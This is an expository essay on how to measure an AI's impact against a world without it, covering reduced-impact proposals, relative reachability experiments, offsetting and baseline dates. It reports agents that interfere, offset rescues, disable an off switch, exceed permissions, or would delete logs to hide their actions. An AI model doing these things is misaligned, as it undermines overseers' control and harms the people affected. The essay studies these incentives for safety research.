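The never-existed standard compares the actual world with one that nobody can inspect, so anyone applying the standard has to specify that other world. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to specify it precisely enough for an AI to use in calculations. They worried that a powerful AI with an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam from one email account, could achieve it by shutting down the internet. They wanted such an AI to leave the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on.

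### A signal that might not arrive

In their design, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire and through something noisy, such as an unstable gas. The signal almost always gets through, an event they call X. There is a tiny chance that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off, which they write as ¬X ("not X"). The baseline is the world given ¬X. Because nobody knows exactly what would happen in that case, the baseline is a probability distribution over the ways the world could turn out.

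The gas creates a chance that the signal to start the AI will be blocked, because "the probability of rain given ¬X" only makes sense if ¬X could happen. The designers can make this chance as small as they like, so they can still count on the AI to run. A blocked signal is also much easier to describe to a machine than its own nonexistence.

The AI then tries to maximise

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R measures how much the world given X differs from the world given ¬X, and μ sets how much that difference matters. The task score has an upper limit, which the AI can nearly reach without great effort, while R has none. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), an earlier post by Armstrong, the example is an AI whose score rises with every paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. It gains nothing from a second thousand, so it has no reason to accept a larger penalty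 for making them.

Choosing μ is hard. The designers could start with a very high value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. But they might lower it a million times without any result, then find that the next step skips useful behaviour and produces dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting. If people learn that the AI did anything, that news alone could affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

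Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed room. The room stops people from seeing whether the AI is on, so that any visible effect comes from the AI's decisions and not from its presence. It isn't meant to contain the AI, since the penalty is supposed to restrain it. *Reduced impact AI* (2013), another of Armstrong's posts, adds that after an hour something overwrites the AI's mind and gives the room "a vigorous shake".

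### Four ways to measure the difference

Comparing the two distributions world by world doesn't give a usable R, because every fully described world either contains a running AI or doesn't, and so has probability zero in one of the two distributions. The standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, divides each world's probability given ¬X by its probability given X, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the worlds given ¬X. In all of those worlds the gas blocked the signal, so their probability given X is zero and the divergence is infinite. This is true even for an AI that sits idle in its room, so every plan carries the same penalty, and the penalty can't guide the AI's choice.

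Armstrong and Levinstein's main remedy is coarse-graining, which means describing worlds less finely. The millions or billions of facts they would compare become variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and two worlds count as the same if they agree on all of them. Each group of matching worlds forms a cell. The same cell can now contain worlds with and without the AI, so its two probabilities can be compared:

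R = the largest value, over all cells V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI only needs to estimate these probabilities, so nobody has to measure the variables. An AI that had already taken over the world could set the variables to any values, so the penalty has to deter it before then.

The formula has a weakness that gets worse as the list of variables grows. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells, and with the AI into any of a million different ones. The two sets of cells don't overlap, yet R is only one in a million, because no single cell is likely. R would be large for an AI that forced the world into one particular cell, but not for one that changed everything unpredictably. Adding up the differences over all the cells, as Armstrong considered doing in 2012, would avoid this problem.

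Another approach measures an AI's impact by the value of knowing X, that the AI was switched on. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) suggests that if an AI has little impact, people who didn't know whether it was switched on would not go far wrong in their predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein quantify this with a large set of utility functions, each of which scores the world by something people might care about. For each function, they compare the expected score given X with the expected score given ¬X, and R is the largest gap. They also repeat the comparison with other facts added. Suppose an AI leaves a town's water supply unchanged in ordinary years but ruins it in a drought. The average gap is small because droughts are rare, but the gap is large when the comparison assumes a drought. The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to supply the utility functions,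 when the hope was to avoid having to specify what people value.

Armstrong and Levinstein's third measure is how much evidence it would take to discover that the AI had run. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no remaining trace probably had very little impact. For an AI, the measure imagines an ideal reasoner examining the world 50 years from now. With all the data, the reasoner might always detect the AI, so the measure is the share of the data it needs. The reasoner compares the hypotheses that the AI ran and that it never ran, and receives a growing random sample until the sample is expected to be more than ten times as likely on one as on the other. An AI that had rebuilt the planet would be obvious from a tiny sample, while one that had made a few paperclips might stay hidden until the sample included nearly all the data. In their formula, the penalty R is this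 share, so a better-hidden AI gets a larger penalty. A designer would have to reverse the measure, for example by subtracting the share from 1.

An AI could still do harm that is undetectable later, however, just as the forgotten Londoner may have been murdered. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that an AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. The reply was that light leaving the Earth would carry evidence of those 49 years, so the ideal reasoner could detect what the AI had done if it had precise data from far away. The inspection could also cover a period of years instead of a single date.

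Finally, one can ignore the content of the two futures and compare only their shapes, such as how widely the probabilities are spread. A powerful AI pursuing a goal would probably make the future more predictable. But the AI might find a tightly controlled future whose statistics look normal. Armstrong and Levinstein also admit that this method gives little understanding of what it compares.

All four measures penalize useful work along with every other effect. If the AI's job is to send a message, one proposed remedy is to leave the message out of the comparison. In the imagined setup, another device produces a random message if the signal fails, and the comparison covers only cases where that message happens to match the AI's. The AI can then affect the world only through what it writes, and nothing in this method makes the message itself safe.

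### Which event, how early, and what people do instead

In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis proposed comparing our world with the closest possible world in which the supposed event happens. Typically, that world has the same history as ours until shortly before the event, when a small "miracle", a local breach of our laws of nature, makes it diverge. It obeys those laws from then on. To imagine that a man had not struck a match, one changes the firing of a few nerves in his arm and leaves his earlier life unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein's gas serves the same purpose as Lewis's miracle without breaking any laws, because it could have blocked the signal.

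A small, late change to history leaves almost everything in place, including the machine and the money spent on it. Removing those too requires changing something earlier, such as the decision to buy the system or the research that led to it. The earlier the change, the more history one has to reconstruct, and that depends on what people would have done instead.

The owner who had spent £230 by day 20, on a £50 licence and 18 daily payments of £10, shows how much this matters:

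| What is different on day 0 | What the owner does instead | His spending by day 20 | Actual spending compared with that world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting signal fails | Leaves the agent off | £50 | £180 more |
| The starting signal fails | Tries again, and the agent does everything a day late | £220 | £10 more |
| He doesn't buy the agent | Does without | £0 | £230 more |
| He doesn't buy the agent | Pays a bookkeeper £15 a day from day 3 | £270 | £40 less |

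The second row still describes a world in which people built the agent, even though the signal failed. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that people who saw their AI fail to start would probably just try again. If they had believed that failure was almost impossible, they might start to doubt everything else they believed about the machine. Either reaction would make ¬X a poor stand-in for a world without the AI.

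Armstrong's remedy, in *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015), is to add a second place where the signal can fail. The signal first passes through a new stage that blocks it one time in a hundred, then through the original stage, which blocks it, say, once in a million attempts. People can't tell which stage blocked it, so if the AI doesn't start, the operators will be about 99.99% sure that the first stage was responsible. A one-in-a-hundred failure wouldn't shock them, and it is common enough for them to have agreed beforehand not to try again at once. The AI, meanwhile, uses as its baseline the world where the original stage fails, in which people stay calm because they wrongly believe the first stage blocked the signal.

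Including the operators' agreement about what to do if the AI fails to start makes the baseline more sensible, but also shows how much of it the designers have to arrange. If the operators had agreed to wait a year instead of a week, the AI's measured impact would be different even if it had done the same things.

### Learning that it failed, or making it fail

In Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, "given" refers to ordinary conditional probability, which is what one should expect after learning that the signal failed. In another footnote, they say they chose this for simplicity and that a designer might prefer a counterfactual, which is what would happen if the signal failed.

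A baseline conditioned on the AI not starting can differ greatly from a world in which only the AI is missing. Suppose the gas blocks the start signal once in 10,000 attempts, and that a power cut, which would also stop the AI from starting, is equally rare. Given that the AI didn't start, there is about a 50% chance of a power cut, so the baseline includes a 50% chance that the hospital next door has no power. An AI that leaves the power on will therefore appear to have changed something, and it could reduce its penalty by causing a power cut with a probability of one half.

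The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard way to avoid this. He represents the world as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find out what an event would cause, one removes the arrows leading into it and sets its value directly, which he calls an intervention. Setting "the AI starts" to false in this way doesn't change the probability of its causes, so the chance of a power cut stays at one in 10,000. Armstrong and Levinstein's gas is meant to make the two methods agree, because a random fluctuation in a gas should not be evidence of anything about the hospital. This works only if nothing else could plausibly stop the signal.

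An intervention still needs care when people have already seen what the AI did. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, Armstrong imagines a juror who hears a journalist say that the accused took part in a brawl. The judge tells the jury to reason as if the accused hadn't taken part. If the juror sets "he took part" to false but keeps her memory of the courtroom, she has to explain why the journalist said it and why the judge reacted. She might infer a conspiracy to frame him, which would make him look innocent, and the judge obviously didn't intend that inference.

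An investigator who supposes that an AI never ran can make the same mistake. If she still assumes that the owner's friend received a message from it, the best remaining explanation is that somebody forged the message. *Reduced impact AI* addresses a version of this problem. If the signal to switch on the AI failed but a sensible message came out anyway, the natural conclusion is that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, switched it on. Daniel Dewey pointed this out to Armstrong, who therefore specifies that the message in the comparison world came from random movements of the gas.

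Pearl's full method for counterfactuals deals with the investigator's problem by using observations in a fixed order. The investigator first uses everything she knows to infer the background, such as what the friend thought of the job offer. She then sets "the AI starts" to false and recalculates everything that depended on it, including whether there was a message, so only the friend's character carries over into the other world. This requires a diagram of what depended on the AI, and drawing one takes most of the effort when the system has dealt with thousands of people.

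### Two AIs that would each do the other's job

Suppose two AIs manage a reservoir, and their operator has told each of them to drain it if the other doesn't. On Monday the first AI drains it. If its starting signal had failed, the second AI would have drained the reservoir that same day, so the first AI appears to have made almost no difference. The second AI does nothing, so removing it would make no difference either. Each AI counts as having almost no effect, but the reservoir is empty and would be full if neither had existed.

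An operator who tries again after a failed start creates the same problem with only one AI, because the second attempt acts as the backup. Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help. If the operator would have started a similar AI three months later, both AIs could plan something terrible for the fourth month, and the outcome of running either one would then match the outcome of running the other instead. An AI might even build its own backup, and then neither would seem to make a difference.

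One response is to remove both AIs at once, which restores the full reservoir, but then somebody has to decide which systems to remove together. If a developer had not released one version of a model, its customers would probably have used the previous version or a competitor's model. Removing all of these models gives a world without AI, from which we could learn little about the version under investigation. Keeping all the substitutes may imply that no version has ever had any influence. It also seems wrong to remove every possible substitute. If the water company had already hired engineers to drain the reservoir on Monday, most people would accept that the AI made little difference, at least to what happened to the fish.

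Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, using a method explained in *Utility vs Probability* (2015). An AI weighs each outcome by its probability and its value, so changing the value can have the same effect on its behaviour as changing the probability. If the first AI gives no weight to outcomes in which the second one is running, it will act as if the second one were off, without having to believe anything false. It would then compare an empty reservoir with a full one and count the whole difference as its own effect. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this as a patch for one problem and don't claim that there are no others.

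Armstrong and Levinstein also make use of the same gap. In their example, a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to hit an approaching asteroid. One AI supplies x and cares only about worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so supplying x has little impact. The other AI reasons the same way about y, and together they save the Earth. The method fails if the AIs are robots that can meet. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that their behaviour becomes undefined. The fix for the backup problem would probably be just as fragile, since two AIs in charge of one reservoir would almost certainly notice each other.

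A related idea is to subtract from an AI's score whatever it would have scored if nobody had switched it on. In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), one AI values paperclips and another values staples. Each can make ten of the items the other wants or one of the items it wants itself. If both choose to make ten, the first AI gets ten paperclips, but it would have got them without running, so its adjusted score is zero. If both make one, the first AI's adjusted score is one. The subtraction gives an AI credit only for what depended on its being on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting this so that the AI ignores a second attempt to start it, but they don't work out how. If used only to measure influence, the subtraction also has the backup problem, because an AI scores zero for a job that a backup would have done.

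### When any difference changes the weather

Even with a single AI and a perfectly specified event, the world with the AI and the world without it will diverge. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. He has apricots instead of biscuits, which helps to persuade him to vote for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by his vote. The effect is enormous, but they don't think it should count as high impact, because almost anything could have changed the result of an election that close.

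Their reply to chaos is to count only effects that someone could predict in advance. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten towns, and the AI's activity will unpredictably change which one. Each town has a 10% chance of being hit given X and a 10% chance given ¬X. The forecasts are identical, so R is zero. *The mathematics of reduced impact* points out that one has to make the two forecasts separately before subtracting them. Estimating how often the two worlds would differ would instead give 90%, since the same town would be hit in both only one time in ten.

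*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) implements the same idea in software. SafeLife is a set of test levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells to earn points, and often destroys patterns that have nothing to do with its task. Some levels contain "spawners" that create new cells at random. After a while, two runs of such a level will look different even if the agent does nothing in either, so comparing single states would wrongly attribute the difference to an idle agent.

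Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare distributions. They run the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then record the next 1,000 states. They also record the 1,000 states that follow the end of the agent's episode. For each set, they work out how often each square of the grid held each type of cell. They then calculate the least work needed to turn one set of averages into the other, where moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares counts as about 0.76, and creating or destroying one counts as 1. A patch of random cells that keeps growing back looks much the same on average whether or not the agent disturbed it, but a fragile pattern that the agent destroyed stays missing from all 1,000 states.

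The method isn't exact. When Wainwright and Eckersley compared two runs without an agent on levels with random cells, they still measured a difference of about 10% of the average number of such cells. More samples reduce this error. A more serious limit is that they assume one long run visits all the typical states of the level. This is reasonable on a small grid, where patterns soon settle down or keep churning, and may be roughly true of weather, but it is often false of history. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could affect the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. 1,000 later states recorded from that world would all contain the same person. A fair distribution would require running the world many times from the beginning.

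Counting only predictable effects also invites the objection that ignorance shouldn't excuse harm. For example, an AI might release a poison when nobody knows who will drink it. Even if no individual's risk changes much, the expected number of deaths rises, and a measure that includes that number will reflect the harm. But this doesn't work if the AI doesn't know that the substance is poisonous, and an AI whose penalty depends on its own predictions has a reason not to find out. Naiff and Goel warn that it may even alter its own model of the world so that its impact appears small.

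Better predictions also cause trouble. In an example that Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong, an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by how much mass is out of place, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial next to this shift. The shift is perfectly predictable, but hardly anybody would care about it.

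Investigators judging a halted system can easily answer part of the objection by using what they have learned since the AI acted. If tests later show that the substance was poisonous, they can count the deaths as part of the AI's influence even though the AI could not have foreseen them. They should still treat the close election as noise, because knowing who won doesn't make the result of that breakfast any more predictable. This approach separates the AI's influence from its blame, which a penalty based on the AI's own forecasts can't do.

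### Where a rerun is possible

Machine unlearning research has a similar aim on a much smaller scale. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hospital's records and must later remove one patient's data. Deleting the patient's file would not change the trained model, so the developer wants a model like one trained without that data.

A method achieves exact unlearning if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training from scratch without the patient's data. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for example in the order in which the model sees the records, so even two correctly retrained models will differ slightly. SafeLife also replaces single states with distributions. The simplest way to meet the definition is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining records.

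Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have also developed approximate methods that adjust the finished model, aiming to make it indistinguishable from a retrained one. A developer can test this, for instance, by checking whether an attacker can still work out that the patient's record was in the training data. But passing such a test only shows that this attacker failed, and some of the student models in the owl experiments would also have passed a simple test. Unlearning does at least have a clear right answer, the retrained model, and the developer can produce it for comparison if the model is small enough.

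Even if retraining works perfectly, it changes only the model. If a doctor changed a patient's treatment because of the old model's advice, retraining won't reverse that change. And if somebody trained another model on the old one's output, that model needs to be retrained separately.

The developer can retrain because it has kept the records and the code, and can start again from an untrained model. Similarly, in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley can copy the opening position of a level and run it without the agent. Nobody has a copy of the world as it was in January, or a list of everything in it that came from the AI. One can remove the AI from a model of the world, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the model predicts what people would have done. In the example of the £230, it depends on whether the owner would have hired a bookkeeper, and he may not know himself.

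## What happens when a system tries to restore the world its inaction would have left?

A designer can turn the dated inaction standard into a goal, so that the agent tries to make the world match the one that would have existed if it had stayed idle from date k. Sometimes this only requires the agent to clean up after itself. But the goal may be impossible to reach, and an agent that pursues it can do damage it would not have done otherwise.

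### One broken vase is enough

Suppose an agent breaks a vase on Monday, and its designer compares the actual world with one in which the agent has done nothing since Sunday. The vase is still whole in the comparison world, and nobody can restore the broken one, so the two worlds will differ whatever the agent does from Tuesday onwards. If the deviation measure registers the difference between a whole vase and a broken one, D(k) will stay above zero.

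The argument applies to any irreversible effect that came after k. If every state the world can still reach differs from the comparison world in something that d measures, then the smallest D(k) the agent can achieve is greater than zero, no matter what else it repairs.

There are two ways around this, and neither helps much. The measure may not register the effect, just as the measure of the owner's spending missed the friend's lost job. Or the same effect may later occur in the comparison world. If a cat would have knocked the vase over on Friday anyway, the vase is broken in both worlds from Friday on, though the agent did nothing to make them match. A designer could rule that out by also comparing the worlds' histories, which differ because the vase broke four days earlier in one of them. But then every action leaves a permanent difference, because nobody can change the fact that it happened.

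The designer can still use D(k) to see how much remains and to compare responses, but she can't wait for it to reach zero. Reducing D(k) also tends to take more action. Suppose the agent has put a second vase on a moving belt. If the agent halts now, that vase will break too, and D(k) will rise. To prevent that, the agent has to go back and lift the vase off.

### Measuring what remains

A measure that is going to guide repairs must distinguish a little irreversible damage from a lot. Krakovna and colleagues designed one for this purpose in 2018, called relative reachability. It starts from how easily an agent can get from a state x to a state y:

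R(x; y) = the largest value, over all policies, of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there, E means the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor. (This R is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty.) If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the measure is undiscounted, so distance makes no difference and R is the best chance of ever getting there.

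The obvious measure of deviation is 1 − R(actual state; baseline state), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. Once an irreversible effect cuts the agent off from the baseline, unreachability stays at its maximum of 1. An agent that had broken one vase could then break ninety-nine more without increasing its measured deviation, and repairing something else would not reduce it.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

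d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here s_t is the actual state, s′_t is the baseline state and |S| is the number of possible states. The formula averages, over all possible states, how much harder each one is to reach from s_t than from s′_t. States that are easier to reach from s_t count as zero.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two vases that an agent can break. There are four states, depending on which vases are whole. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two, the present state and the one with both vases broken. Measured against the state with both vases whole, and without discounting, the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent breaks the second vase, the deviation rises to 0.75. The agent can never bring the deviation back below 0.5, but it still has a reason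 to leave the second vase alone.

The formula has some gaps as a test of whether influence has ended. The undiscounted version ignores anything the agent could reverse, such as a dictionary left on a desk. R also depends on what the agent could reach, and an agent that has been off since Wednesday can't reach anything. An investigator would instead have to ask what people could still reach. Krakovna and colleagues add that the exact calculation is practical only for very small worlds, because it covers every pair of states. They also note that it gives all states equal weight, although people care about some far more than others.

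### Rescuing a vase and then breaking it

Krakovna and colleagues tried these measures in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state and updates it with experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and made no random exploratory moves in the last 1,000.

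For each penalty, the researchers tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. A score of 0 therefore means none of the eight strengths worked. The program also had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, so poor predictions of the baseline can't explain the failures.

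In the sushi restaurant, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It has two equally short routes, and on one of them it pushes the dish off the conveyor belt before the diner can eat it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had no reason to prefer either route and happened to take the harmless one most of the time. With relative reachability and the starting state baseline, the score fell to 0. The starting state has a dish on the belt, and once the diner has eaten it, every state with a dish is out of reach, so the agent could lower its penalty through interference, by preventing the meal. With the initial inaction baseline, the score was close to 1, because the diner also eats the dish in the world where the agent does nothing.

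The second test exposed a fault in the initial inaction baseline. The agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so after the rescue the actual world differs from the baseline at every remaining step, and the agent receives a small penalty each time. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but one penalized with discounted relative reachability scored 0. It took the vase off, collected its points, and put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior called offsetting.

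In both tests, an agent with no penalty behaved much better than the agents that failed. Those agents caused damage only because of the penalty, which the designers had added to prevent damage.

Some versions escaped:

| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting state baseline | Sushi, initial inaction baseline | Vase, starting state baseline | Vase, initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Offsets |
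| Unreachability, undiscounted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Interferes | Passes | Passes | Offsets |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, counting only losses | Interferes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, counting losses and gains | Interferes | Passes | Passes | Offsets |

The unreachability measure passed the sushi test with the starting state baseline by accident. The agent can't get back to the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect its choices. On AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Victoria Krakovna called this an artefact of the toy world and said she would have expected the measure to cause interference.

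The undiscounted measures that passed the vase test did so for a better reason. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, since the agent could always put it back and let it break. The agent loses no options, so it incurs no penalty and has nothing to offset. If the measure also counts gains in options, the rescue does incur a penalty, because a whole vase gives the agent options that a broken one doesn't. But a measure that counts only losses lets the agent leave any reversible mess behind without penalty, and in another of the group's tests, an agent using this version disabled its own off switch.

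Krakovna and colleagues also tested attainable utility, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. With this measure, the agent interfered with the sushi under the starting state baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent offset its rescue of the vase when the measure counted both gains and losses. When the measure counted only losses, the agent sometimes left the vase alone, probably because training had not fully settled. The stepwise inaction baseline, which renews the comparison at every step, stopped the offsetting for every measure.

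### Offsetting by a more capable agent

An agent on a small grid can do little worse than break a vase, but a powerful AI could kill people. Suppose people ask it to cure cancer, and its deviation measure includes annual deaths. The patients would have died if the AI had done nothing, so after the cure it could bring annual deaths back to the baseline by killing as many people as it had saved. As in the vase test, the agent would finish the task, collect the reward and then cancel the result that made the task worth doing.

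The AI might also try to keep everything else as it would have been. It could alter its programmers' minds so that they act as they would have if it had stayed idle. It could spread through the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected position. These thought experiments illustrate how a harmless-sounding instruction to change nothing else can require enormous activity.

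They also suggest that the initial inaction baseline doesn't eliminate interference. In the sushi test, the diner behaves the same way whatever the agent does, but real people respond to an agent's actions, for example by celebrating a cure or changing their plans because of it. Each response departs from the baseline, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

Krakovna defined interference more exactly on AXRP, saying that an agent with no task should do best by doing nothing, and that a penalty creates an interference incentive if it gives the agent a reason to do anything else. To meet this condition, she and her coauthors designed a reward for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that an idle agent could also have completed. The agent gets no credit for saving the sushi, because an idle agent would have let the diner eat it. They reported in 2020 that the method avoided interference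 in their gridworlds, but Krakovna said they could prove this only for worlds without chance events. The condition also applies only to an agent without a task. It doesn't rule out altering the programmers' minds, because that AI began with a task and would be suppressing their reactions to its work.

Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of measuring an AI's impact by how easily the AI can be detected creates a different incentive. An agent whose goal was to stay undetected could do well by repairing what it had changed, but also by deleting its logs, wiping the messages it had sent and destroying the backups.

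This is an inference from how the measure works, not an experimental result. The incentive to delete records would be weaker under the original proposal, because an ideal reasoner with data from the whole world might notice the deletion. Human investigators often have little besides the logs. An agent that had destroyed its records could look to them like one that had done nothing, and they would be unable to apply any of the three standards. Lindner and colleagues describe offsetting in general as the agent covering up its tracks, by which they mean undoing the results of its earlier actions. Here the agent would also be destroying the evidence of those actions.

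### Closing the door

People often want an agent to undo an effect of its own actions. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase or a burglar may walk in. In the world where the agent did nothing, the door is shut, so the initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to shut it on the way out. Shutting the door is also offsetting, and a householder would want the agent to do it.

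Cases like this changed Krakovna's view of offsetting, which she and her coauthors had treated in 2018 as a fault to eliminate. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020), she argued that whether an agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent should close the door again because it opened it only to get to the shop, but it should leave the vase intact because it took the vase off the belt to save it.

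She proposed keeping the initial inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing what the task was meant to achieve. In the vase test, the agent would get 1 point for every time step in which the vase was intact, instead of 50 points once for moving it. The agent would then lose all its later points if it put the vase back, so it would leave the vase alone as long as the penalty was smaller than the reward.

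Krakovna said on AXRP that the original reward also led the agent, in her first version of the test, to keep putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to earn more points. She prevented this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back, which she called a bit of a hack. By the time of the interview, she thought the reward was poorly designed, and she was less enthusiastic about the test.

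Lindner and colleagues explain why such rewards are common. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. They seldom reward every consequence that made the task worth doing, because all but the simplest tasks have too many. The agent then has a reason to undo any consequence that incurs a penalty but earns no reward.

They accept Vika's distinction between means and results but have three objections to her remedy:

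- A state in which the task is complete can still have harmful side effects. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore them.
- Some tasks have no moment of completion. An agent that runs a chemical plant, for instance, may earn reward continuously in proportion to output.
- An agent that keeps earning points after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

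Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna, raised a related difficulty. If an AI invents a cure for cancer, the cured people will live longer and do many things with the extra years. No designer could list all these benefits in a reward function, and an agent under the initial inaction baseline would have a reason to undo any that were left out. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and said she had no good answer.

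Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram instead of a list. For a task with a definite goal state, the designer marks everything that the goal state causes and gives the agent no incentive to interfere with those effects. The agent may undo anything else. The vase survives because it is off the belt, so the agent should leave it intact. Reaching the shop doesn't cause the door to be open, so the agent can close it.

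This rule works well for both examples but has trouble with one of the cases in Filan's post *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*. An agent builds a nuclear power plant that causes some pollution, and people want the agent to clean it up. If the pollution comes from running the plant, then it is a consequence of the goal state, as the electricity is, and the rule would protect both. A causal diagram shows the plant's effects but not which of them people wanted. Krakovna thought that separating wanted effects from unwanted ones might require information about human preferences. The right answers to such cases are also open to doubt, and Filan warns that he has probably misjudged at least one of his cases or included one that makes no sense.

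Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem. Vika explains in a comment on her post that the baseline describes what happens by default and is meant to filter out changes the agent didn't cause. It was never meant to describe a good world, which is part of the difficulty. A designer who makes the baseline a goal is asking the agent to bring about the default, even if that includes a broken vase or patients dying of cancer.

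### From which date?

The date k determines which of its actions the agent should try to undo. Suppose a company installs an agent in January to run its warehouse, and in February the agent rearranges the shelves. On 3 March the manager tells it to move the stock to a new building. On 4 March the agent props open a fire door to get the stock out. It finishes the move on 10 March and receives its reward. On 12 March it cancels the company's insurance without permission to save money. On 20 March the manager orders it to stop.

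At least five dates are defensible, and each leaves different effects in place, because they are present in both worlds:

| Inaction counted from | Effects left in place | Who has a reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| January, when the company first deployed the agent | Only those of buying and installing it | Someone the agent has harmed, who wants all its actions to count |
| 3 March, the start of the task | The rearranged shelves | A manager who was happy with the agent's earlier work |
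| 10 March, the last reward | The shelves, the moved stock and the open fire door | A developer who wants finished work to stand |
| 12 March, just before the first unauthorised act | The same, plus any permitted work on 11 March | A company that wants to keep what it asked for and undo the rest |
| 20 March, the order to stop | Everything, including the cancelled insurance | A supplier who wants the case closed, or an operator who no longer trusts the agent to repair anything |

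The January date is the most disruptive one to use as a goal. The agent would have to move the stock back and put the shelves in their old order, even though the staff have learned the new one and customers have the new address. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may have made a large change because people had a good reason to want it, or before anyone required it to have a low impact. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent would still have to reverse the change as far as possible, whatever harm that caused.

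They are more favourable to counting inaction from the start of a short planning window. Some tasks need a temporary disturbance, like an open door, and people want the agent to undo it. Even unwanted offsetting probably does less harm within a short window, since few people will have started relying on the change. Counting from 3 March works in roughly this way. It gives the agent a reason to close the fire door, but also a reason to carry the stock back to the old building unless its reward protects the move. The comparison can also miss effects that arrive after the window ends.

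If a designer can't write a reward that protects the finished task, Vika's fallback is to start a new comparison world whenever the agent receives a reward. The new world begins from the state at that moment and runs on with the agent idle. The stock has then been moved in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to move it back. This assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer doesn't also give small ones for partial progress, since each of those would restart the comparison too.

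The open fire door is in both worlds too, so after 10 March the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna therefore adds an inaction rollout at each reset, which is a prediction of what will follow if the agent does nothing more. This penalises the agent for the predicted consequences of the open door before the baseline resets, so the agent has a reason to close the door before it collects its reward. An investigator who used the same date without this check would overlook the open door. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that resetting the baseline when a task is complete "feels a bit hacky".

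The first unauthorised act is a natural date for a company that was happy with the agent's work until then, but it is the hardest date to establish. The manager and the supplier may disagree about whether the agent had permission to prop open a fire door, and if it didn't, the date moves back to 4 March. New evidence can also move the date, as when Anthropic's review in July found a break-in from April. A company can't write this date into a contract in advance, but it can write in the rule for finding it and say who will apply the rule. Everything the agent did after this date counts as influence, so a bill it correctly paid on 15 March would count along with the cancelled insurance.

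Counting the agent's inaction from the order to stop gives the stopping standard again. To meet it, the agent only has to do nothing. Of the five dates, this is the only one for which the goal is certain to be achievable when the order comes, because nothing the agent did before then counts.

Counting inaction from a later date can make an impossible standard achievable, even if nothing is repaired. Suppose the agent dropped a crate of glasses on 5 March. If inaction counts from 3 March, D(k) can never return to zero, because the glasses are intact in the world where the agent did nothing. If it counts from 10 March, the glasses are broken in both worlds, so they don't keep D(k) above zero. Someone who insists on a standard the agent can fully meet may therefore end up choosing a date after the worst of the damage.

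Later dates don't always favour the agent. If the date falls after the original act, a repair counts as new influence, as with the cancelled payment. But if the agent closed the fire door on 6 March and its goal counted inaction from 5 March, the earlier date would give it a reason to open the door again.

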